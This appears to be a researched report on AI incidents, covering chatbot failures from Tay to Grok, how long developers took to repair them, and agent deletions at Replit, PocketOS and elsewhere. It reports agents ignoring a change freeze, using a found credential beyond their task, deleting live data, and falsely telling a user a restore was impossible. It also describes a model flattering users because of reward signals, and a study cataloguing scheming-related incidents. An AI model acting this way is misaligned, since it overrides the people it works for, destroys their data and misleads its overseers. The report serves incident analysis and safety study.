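Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and the chatbot turned offensive within hours. It posted its last tweet just after midnight on March 24. The Next Web puts the episode at 16 hours. A Microsoft spokesperson told Hernandez (2016), in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*, that the company learned of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay "within the first 24 hours". Microsoft gave no exact time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 16 hours passed before it noticed the problem and how much it then spent deciding what to do.

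On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it began tweeting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft shut it down again and later released a different chatbot instead.

Microsoft took longer to respond to problems with Bing's chatbot, known internally as Sydney. It opened a preview to selected users on February 7, 2023. Eight days later, *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week, acknowledged that the chatbot's tone could go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested two reasons: very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

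On February 17 (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023), Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn is one question and one reply. The cap did not change the model, but a fault that appears after 15 questions can hardly occur in a conversation of five. Microsoft wrote in its announcement that most people found their answer within five turns.

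Many users disagreed. The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports a later increase to 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day. Conversations of 15 questions were possible again by then, so Microsoft must have either improved the model or accepted some of the risk.

The cap came ten days after the launch, but the behavior started before the launch. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points to a complaint on Microsoft's support forum from November 23, 2022, in which a user in India described the same rudeness and strange stories. Microsoft acknowledged the problem 84 days after that complaint. A company spokesperson told Futurism that testing of Sydney, with earlier models, had begun more than a year before the launch.

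A year of testing did not reveal the problem. Microsoft explained in a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that its internal tests would not typically include such long conversations. A reader's comment under an article by Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes someone who was apparently on the Bing team as saying that nobody had complained about this kind of thing. Someone had complained, so the complaint may never have reached the people who could act on it.

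### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of any of these failures. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched the early reactions for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

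The flattery came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

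Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks, and three of them raised no objection:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality, gave generally good results.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions such as those about suicide.
- In a trial that gave the new version to a small number of users, they liked it.
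- Expert testers, who talked to the model at length, reported that it "felt" slightly off.

None of the automated tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discourage it. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) adds that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the update, known internally as HH. Team members opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. But people in the trial came back to HH more often each day than to the alternatives, and OpenAI released it.

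OpenAI gives a slightly different account, saying that its testers had not explicitly raised sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. In both accounts, people inside the company sensed a problem before the release, but the company gave more weight to favorable user data. If their warnings count as recognition, OpenAI recognized this failure before it started, and better monitoring after the release would have saved at most three days.

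The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to, because OpenAI went back only to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman had just said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The New York Times reports that the company didn't go back further because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt so that it gave a set response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement that VentureBeat quotes in full. Grok stopped bringing up "white genocide" within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI did not publish when it noticed the change or when it reversed it. It explained itself late the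 next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than 24 hours.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out.

The July failure began 54 days after the one in May. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's timeline, which starts with a software update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. The update accidentally restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI noticed the antisemitic replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled Grok's replies on X 16 hours after the update, at about 3 PM Pacific (6 PM Eastern), which fits press reports that the account froze on Tuesday evening.

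These times imply that xAI took at most 13 hours to notice the problem and at least three more to stop it. In May the company had promised a round-the-clock team, but by its own account it first saw the replies in the morning. The shutdown was also incomplete, because people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Late on Friday, July 11, xAI announced it had removed the old instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system.

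The start date is open to dispute. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added a published instruction over the July 4 weekend telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that instruction contributed, the failure lasted up to four days before xAI disabled the replies.

### Failures that took months

No single update explains why ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI was slow to notice the problem. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received many odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them like no one else did and was revealing secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The New York Times reports that the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not for signs of distress.

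That same month, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Some of the researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Colleagues doubted the study was rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't adopt the idea until months later.

The first large change was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. The same post, from August 26, acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had publicly described a milder problem with long conversations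 in a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but paying customers protested. The company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October, it updated GPT-5 and began transferring sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about 11 months after the first emails. OpenAI kept it available to programmers and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

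OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that ChatGPT could now keep short notes on earlier warning signs, so that a worrying request in a new conversation would not look harmless. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of safe replies improved by 50%. If that is a relative increase, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, since the new one can't exceed 100%, and these tests must have been much harder than those on which OpenAI reported 95% in October. The company called the problem a long-term challenge.

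xAI was slow to fix Grok's image tool for a different reason. The behavior was public and xAI knew how to restrict it, but its first restrictions covered only part of the problem. Users began making large numbers of sexualized images in late December 2025. On January 9, xAI limited the tool to paying subscribers, who could still make the same images. Critics quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) called this step "insulting" and "not effective".

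On January 14, the company announced that nobody could use Grok's account on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW. Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves to the chatbot and asked for sexualized versions. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. Some of the earliest requests may have come before the new measures took full effect. But Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described the behavior as continuing on February 3, even when reporters warned that the person in the picture had not consented.

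The Independent notes that after the restrictions, Grok's account on X no longer produced the same flood of images. xAI had therefore reduced the most visible part of the problem within about three weeks, but the private chatbot still accepted many of the same requests.

### How long repairs took

The next table gives the intervals for these seven of the 18 incidents. Each interval starts when the behavior began, except in the last row.

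| Incident | Recognition | First mitigation | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Less than a day | Less than a day | Less than 2 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | At most 13 hours | 16 hours | About 4 days |
| Tay | Less than 16 hours | 16 hours | 7 days |
| Bing | 8 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| ChatGPT's flattery | 3 days | 3 days | About 100 days |
| Grok's images | About a week | About 2 weeks | Open after more than a month |
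| ChatGPT's suicide and delusion cases | Start unknown | About 5 months after recognition | Open more than 13 months after recognition |

The time to a first mitigation ranged from less than a day to about five months, with a median of three days. The time to a lasting fix ranged from less than two days to more than 13 months, with a median of ten days. If the rollback of GPT-4o counts as a lasting fix despite GG's own flattery, the median time to a lasting fix is seven days.

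Developers often took longer to notice a failure than to respond to it. Microsoft took eight days to acknowledge Bing's problem and two more to cap conversations, and OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt within hours of concluding that an update was faulty. The suicide and delusion cases are the clear exception, since five months passed between the first emails and the release of GPT-5.

Seven cases are too few to establish a typical repair time. If they were independent random draws, the chance that all seven would fall on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. We could then be 98% confident that the median time to a lasting fix lies between the shortest and longest observed times, a range from under two days to over a year. But the cases are not independent random draws, because all seven involve just three companies and each drew enough press attention to put its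 developer under pressure. A fault in an obscure chatbot could last much longer.

The two open cases need special treatment because we know only that their true durations are at least as long as those observed so far. Statisticians call such observations censored. The same problem arises in medicine when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because the patients who survive longest are the most likely to be missing.

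Dropping unresolved failures makes repairs look faster for the same reason. The five closed cases have a median of seven days and a mean of about 25. Including the open cases at their minimum durations raises the median to ten days and the mean to at least 80. The median is the safer figure because it depends only on the open cases having lasted longer than ten days. The mean will keep rising as long as those cases stay open.

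A method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator keeps each open case in the calculation for as long as somebody has observed it. Four of the seven failures had a lasting fix within ten days, which leaves 3/7 open. The table follows the image case only until Reuters' article in February, so it drops out after a little over a month. Of the two failures that remain under observation, one ended at about 100 days. The estimated share still open after that is

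3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14,

or about 21%. Someone who looked only at the five closed cases would put it at zero.

### The tools of repair

The quickest fix is to edit the system prompt, but the developer has to know what to change. In July 2025 xAI's engineers had to remove instructions piece by piece and test the results to find the three that caused the trouble. An edit may also only soften a behavior the model learned in training, which is why OpenAI followed its Sunday-night edit with a rollback.

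A rollback, which replaces the whole model with an earlier version, took OpenAI about a day. A company can roll back without understanding the fault, as long as it has an earlier version without the fault and is willing to lose the update's improvements. OpenAI's return to GG did not fully meet either condition.

Developers can also restrict the product without changing the model. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations, xAI stopped Grok from replying on X, and both measures worked immediately. These limits also affect everyone who was using the product harmlessly, so companies soon come under pressure to lift them. A limit also has to address the specific fault. Microsoft's cap prevented the long conversations in which Bing went wrong. When xAI restricted image generation to subscribers, fewer people could make sexualized images, but the tool's behavior didn't change.

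Retraining is the slowest fix, but it may be the only adequate one for faults that depend on how a model judges a situation. A short instruction can't make a model reliably recognize when enthusiasm about a theory has become a delusion. OpenAI had to define good and bad replies with the help of more than 170 clinicians, then build tests, train the model and check that it had not become worse at other things. Many users found the safer model cold. The New York Times reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

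### Why some failures end quickly and others return

The failures that companies fixed quickly were visible to many people and had begun recently, and most had a single known change as their cause. Anyone on X could read Grok's posts, and xAI only had to check what it had changed the night before. No update had caused Bing's fault, but users published so many screenshots that Microsoft could see the pattern within days.

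In the suicide and delusion cases, the conversations were private and the fault built up over weeks of messages. It had several causes, including ChatGPT's training, its memory of earlier conversations and the length of some chats. Users who liked the replies sent OpenAI the same signals of satisfaction as any other happy customer.

A failure tends to return when the developer removes its immediate cause but not the process that produced it. After the May 2025 failure, xAI promised to stop employees from bypassing its review of prompt changes. Its account of the July failure doesn't mention anyone bypassing a review, so the promised checks may have worked as intended and still missed the problem. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers asked the company which checks it had actually introduced. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would add sycophancy tests to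 its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release. These changes address the decision that went wrong in April, but the later rise in replies encouraging dependency suggests that they didn't catch everything.

A repair, however fast, only prevents further harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 270,000 for each day of delay, and no later restriction could delete the copies that people had saved. Offensive text is easier to clean up. Somebody removed many of Grok's replies in May, and most people who had read them were no worse off. An agent's mistake may be impossible to reverse, such as sending an email that the recipient has already opened or deleting a file that has no backup. A first mitigation three days later would protect only the people whom the agent hadn't yet affected.

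## What changes when a model acts instead of only writing

If a chatbot wrongly recommends deleting a database, the data is safe until a person runs the command. An agent with access to the database can run the command itself. The damage then depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo the result.

The table lists four deletions that news outlets blamed on agents in 2025 and 2026. The last probably didn't involve an agent at all.

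| Case | Task | Access | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app for a business community | The live database | Records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies | Complete, by restoring an earlier version |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test environment | A credential for the company's whole hosting account | The live database and, it seemed, its recent backups | Apparently complete, after about three days |
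| Claude Code, September 2026 | Rebuilding a test copy of a project | The developer's own files | 48,218 files and the local version history | None reported |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | No agent established | No agent established | The finished edit of a television season | Editors must recut it from raw footage |

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company's agent had deleted live data. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, confirmed that the PocketOS data had been deleted. But the two owners are the only source for what they told their agents to do and for most of what the agents wrote afterward. The only source for the September case is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

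The Swedish story began on October 14, 2026, when the newspaper *Aftonbladet* quoted unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about any use of AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Its program director then denied that an agent had acted independently, but Landymore (2026) pointed out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this didn't rule AI out. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026) wrote in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in that finding, but the only evidence against it is anonymous, so the case shouldn't count as an agent incident.

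### No reader in between

Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with it. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze. The app's test version used the live database, though SaaStr had assumed it used a separate one. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the data.

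If a chatbot had only suggested the same commands, Lemkin would have had to run them on the database himself, and he would probably have remembered the freeze. Readers don't catch every error, as the Air Canada customer found, but they provide a check that is independent of the model. If readers stopped nine out of ten bad suggestions, letting the same model act without them would cause ten times the damage.

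People still read some of what agents produce, but they focus on the plan. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. All three agent deletions came from decisions about how to do the task.

Replit's agent also made an ordinary chatbot error when it told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. This false statement could do harm only if he believed it. He tried the restore anyway, and it worked. SaaStr describes the statement as a lie and an attempt at concealment. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, which would explain the false statement without any intent to deceive. Nobody has published evidence that shows which account is correct.

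### Many actions per task

A chatbot's answer is a single output, while an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. Suppose each action has the same small probability p of doing harm, and that no action affects the chances of another. The probability that one action is harmless is 1 − p. The probability that all n actions in a task are harmless is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one harmful action is whatever remains:

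1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and a task takes 200 actions. The formula gives 1 − 0.99999^200, or about 0.2%. At a million tasks a day, about 2,000 would include at least one harmful action. A chatbot that wrote one reply per task, with the same error rate, would produce ten harmful replies a day.

Both inputs are invented. As long as n × p is small, the result is very close to n × p, so a task twice as long is twice as risky. For much longer tasks the probability levels off below 100%:

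| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 200 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 18% |
| 200,000 | 86% |

A developer whose agents take on tasks ten times as long must therefore make each action ten times as safe to keep the risk per task the same. The best public data on how long agents work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The median stretch of work, or turn, stayed at around 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most tasks are still short, and the formula matters most for the few long ones.

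What counts as an action isn't always obvious. In the September case, a developer was repairing software that analyzes past prices of stock options. He had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and ten of the eleven repair jobs went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", his name for a test copy of the project.

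Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions intact but followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

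In the formula, n should be the number of decisions the agent makes, which may be far smaller than the number of operations a computer carries out as a result. One faulty script determined all 55,550 deletions, so they should not be counted as separate chances to go wrong.

### Speed

The script ran for 103 seconds, so it deleted about 540 files a second. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says deleting the company's database took nine seconds. Among the seven chatbot failures with known dates, the median time to a first mitigation was three days. A chatbot failure usually does harm for as long as people use the faulty version, so a company that reacts within hours prevents most of it. In these two agent cases, reacting in five minutes would have prevented nothing. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is very fast compared with the response to chatbot incidents.

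Monitoring an agent as it works has the same weakness. Claude Code users approve each action by default, but they can let it run without approval. Anthropic found that newer users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is a sensible way to catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but nobody can read, understand and interrupt a single command that takes effect in seconds.

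In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The September agent is a counterexample because it told the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something," although the script had already finished by then.

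### The reach of permissions

The worst thing an agent can do depends on its access, which may be much wider than its task requires. On April 24, 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had an agent working in its staging environment, a test version kept apart from the live service. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway's servers.

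To do that it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every command in the Railway account, including deleting live data. Railway's system carried out the request at once, as it would have for any program with a valid token.

Crane and Railway disagree about who is to blame for how much access the token gave. Crane says that every Railway token gives complete control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. On either account, nobody had decided to let this agent delete live data. It was able to because the token was on a disk it could read. To know what an agent could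 destroy, an owner therefore has to consider everything it might find as well as what it was given.

PocketOS had also instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and the Replit case supports this. A written rule changes how likely a model is to take an action, but the model can still take it unless it lacks the necessary permission.

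In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The agent used a tool called Prisma, which needs a "shadow" database for scratch work and empties it before each use. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) recounts how the agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow, which erased the contents of all 22 tables. The developer could restore most of the data. The account comes entirely from his own Reddit post. If the agent had had only a test database or read-only access, the same mistake would not have erased any live data. Ezell and colleagues list such excess access among the causes of agent incidents, because it also gives an attacker more to exploit.

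### Actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is the only large measurement of its kind among the sources here, and it suggests most of what agents do can be undone.

But whether an action can be undone depends partly on the systems around it. Wiping a volume on Railway also deletes its backups, as the company's documentation warned, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars that the system had no record of. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

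The data came back on April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which quotes Crane's confirmation. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Many early reports of a permanent loss were therefore wrong, but the recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption to the rental companies.

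In a thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another Railway customer that a volume deleted on April 13 through the same programming interface could not be recovered. An agent may not have been involved in this deletion. The two customers lost data within two weeks of each other, and only the one whose case became famous is known to have recovered it.

The September developer had no current copy of his project outside his computer. The deletion also damaged the project's history in Git, which still listed thousands of file names but had lost their contents. In Sweden, too, the loss was lasting because a backup failed. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s estimate of hundreds of days of lost work. Without a working backup, the files would have been lost whether a person or an agent deleted them.

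### From harmful actions to lasting damage

The 2,000 tasks a day in the earlier illustration are not 2,000 disasters. Someone may stop the action in time, or reverse it afterward. Multiplying by the chance of each failure gives

lasting damage = tasks × chance of a harmful action × chance that nobody stops it × chance that nobody can undo it.

Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one. The last factor, for example, is the share of *harmful and unstopped* actions that are irreversible.

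Anthropic's study gives rough values for the last two factors. It found that 0.8% of actions were irreversible and that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, leaving 27% without one. At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, appeared to cover 80% of tool calls. The table's first column of numbers uses the measured shares. The second assumes that people catch only half the harmful actions they could have stopped and that 10% of harmful actions are irreversible.

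| | Measured shares | Less favorable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day with a harmful action (illustrative) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 27% | 63.5% |
| Chance that nobody can undo it | 0.8% | 10% |
| Tasks a day with lasting damage | 4 | 127 |

The results differ by a factor of about 30, although both columns have the same number of harmful actions. The first result is almost certainly too low, because it rests on the assumptions that a human in the loop stops every harmful action and that harmful actions are no harder to undo than harmless ones. Coding agents mostly read and edit files, which is easy to reverse, but harmful actions include a disproportionate number of deletions and messages to outsiders.

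The measured shares depend on classifications that Claude made from the context of single actions, and Anthropic couldn't read the underlying data because of its privacy rules. In checks, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. But a customer may review an agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests rather than real work. The data also come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up almost half of all tool calls. As agents spread to finance or customer service, the share of irreversible actions could rise, because a payment or an email is harder to take back than a change to code.

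### Where independence fails

The compounding formula assumes that every action carries the same risk, but in the documented cases, much of the risk came from the setup. If an agent can't tell a live database from a test one, any command it runs could damage live data. Locking the agent into a test environment lets it run thousands of bad commands safely.

Suppose that 999 in 1,000 tasks have no risk at all, and that in the remaining one each action has a 1% chance of doing harm. The average across all actions is still 1 in 100,000. The chance of harm in a risky task of 200 actions is

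1 − 0.99^200 = 87%.

Of a million tasks a day, 1,000 are risky and about 870 of those go wrong, fewer than half the 2,000 that the simple formula predicts. The total number of harmful actions is the same, but they affect fewer people, often more than once. For a given average error rate, clustering always lowers the number of tasks affected. It also makes the average a poor guide to any one user's risk, which in this example is either zero or 87%.

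Actions in complex tasks are the most likely to go wrong and also the least supervised. Anthropic estimates that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. People can't easily approve each step when there are hundreds, and those who attempt complex tasks may be experienced users who trust the agent more. If simple and complex tasks had equal numbers of actions, 23% of all actions would have no human involved. If errors were also nine times as common in the complex tasks, 31% of errors would have no human involved. Multiplying the number of errors by 23% would therefore understate how many nobody stops.

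On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. If it stops at the right moments, complex tasks are less dangerous than their error rate suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments, and the PocketOS agent didn't ask about the credential.

### Many copies with one flaw

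Human engineers also delete live databases, but one engineer's misunderstanding doesn't quickly spread to a hundred thousand others. Copies of a model share the same tendencies, and when a developer releases a new version, every agent that runs on it changes at once.

Such a flaw may concentrate the harm on a few days without changing the average. If the 2,000 harmful tasks a day were independent, the daily number would rarely fall outside the range from about 1,910 to 2,090, and a company could plan for it. If agents normally did no harm but a shared flaw caused 200,000 harmful tasks on one day in 100, the average would still be 2,000 a day. A company that tested its agents on any of the other 99 days would find nothing, and when the flaw struck, its support staff and insurer would face a hundred times the average. The chatbot record shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, since a single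 edit changed Grok's replies to everyone.

Several reports about Claude models describe similar mistakes. In the July case, Opus 5 mistook a live database for a scratch copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the same model mistook a user's home directory, which held all his personal files, for a temporary backup. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the deletion came after an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain its actions, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

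These cases suggest a shared tendency to treat live data as disposable, but they don't establish one. A model's later explanation is new text and may not describe what produced the action. Claude is also among the most widely used coding agents, so it would appear in many such stories even if it made this mistake no more often than other agents. Measuring the tendency would require running different models many times on the same tasks.

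A flaw can also lie in a service that many agents use. Until late April 2026, anyone who deleted a Railway volume through the API lost it immediately, while customers who used the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Any agent with a token that permitted deletion could therefore cause the same loss with a single command. Railway (2026) then extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, which protected all of its customers at once, whatever model their agents ran on.

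### What makes actions easier to control than text

Actions leave better evidence than conversations do, because a conversation log can't show what a person came to believe. The September script kept a log, so the developer could say exactly how many files it had deleted and trace the fault to the junctions. Railway could identify the single request that removed PocketOS's data. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such activity logs and give them to investigators after an incident.

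Owners can also prevent whole classes of harmful actions. Replit separated test data from live data after Lemkin's case, and its documentation now describes a separate live database for each published app. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, would probably have kept the September script from reaching files outside the mirror. Claude Code has one, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux component. No comparable barrier exists for text. A developer can filter a chatbot's replies for dangerous instructions, but a sentence that comforts one user may reinforce another's delusion.

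The clearest advantage of agents over chatbots is that the harm they do can be easier to reverse. As far as anyone has reported, Lemkin and PocketOS got back everything they had lost. Nobody can undo the harm to someone who has followed a chatbot's advice to stop taking a medicine, or to a woman whose altered photograph strangers have saved. On the severity scale used for chatbots, the Replit case is level 2 because the harm was recoverable, while five of the 18 chatbot incidents are level 4. The worst documented harm from language models has so far come through text, but that may be because few agents yet control anything that could kill a person.

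Anthropic describes Claude Code as read-only by default, so it must ask before it changes code or systems, though users can grant standing permission for routine tasks. The company opposes requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. A person could instead review only the irreversible actions. If these make up 0.8% of all actions, as in Anthropic's own figures, a task of 200 actions would contain fewer than two on average, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully.

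Some irreversible actions are hard to recognize in advance. Sending an email is plainly irreversible, but the September script looked like the removal of an old copy, and the Prisma command was meant only to compare two versions of a database's structure. A person asked to approve either might well have said yes. Delayed deletion and separate backups would still have worked, because they don't depend on anyone spotting the dangerous command.

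## What catalogs of agent incidents show

In 2026, researchers published four catalogs of agent incidents, with between 44 and 698 cases each. None of them has data on how many runs produced those incidents, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. They can still show which failures recur and how much harm the known cases did.

### Complaints collected from X

An agent that deletes somebody's folder seldom makes the news, so databases built on news miss most such cases. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked instead for evidence that users had posted on X. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. The UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the project. They searched for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI along with either a word for misbehavior, such as "sabotage", or an expression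 of alarm. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared conversation.

An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The study also counts "scheming-related" behavior, which needs only to be covert or against the user's wishes. This includes an agent openly ignoring an order, so many of the study's incidents aren't scheming in the full sense.

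| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Claude scored each post by how strongly it supported the claim that scheming-related behavior had really happened:

| Score | Evidence in the post | Incidents |
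|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | Not counted |
| 1 | Clearly an ordinary error or misuse by the user | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without a transcript or screenshot | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary error is at least as likely | Not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behavior, but incomplete evidence or unclear context | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an ordinary error less likely, but partial, minor or somewhat doubtful | 516 |
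| 6 | Strong evidence of behavior that was limited in scope | 152 |
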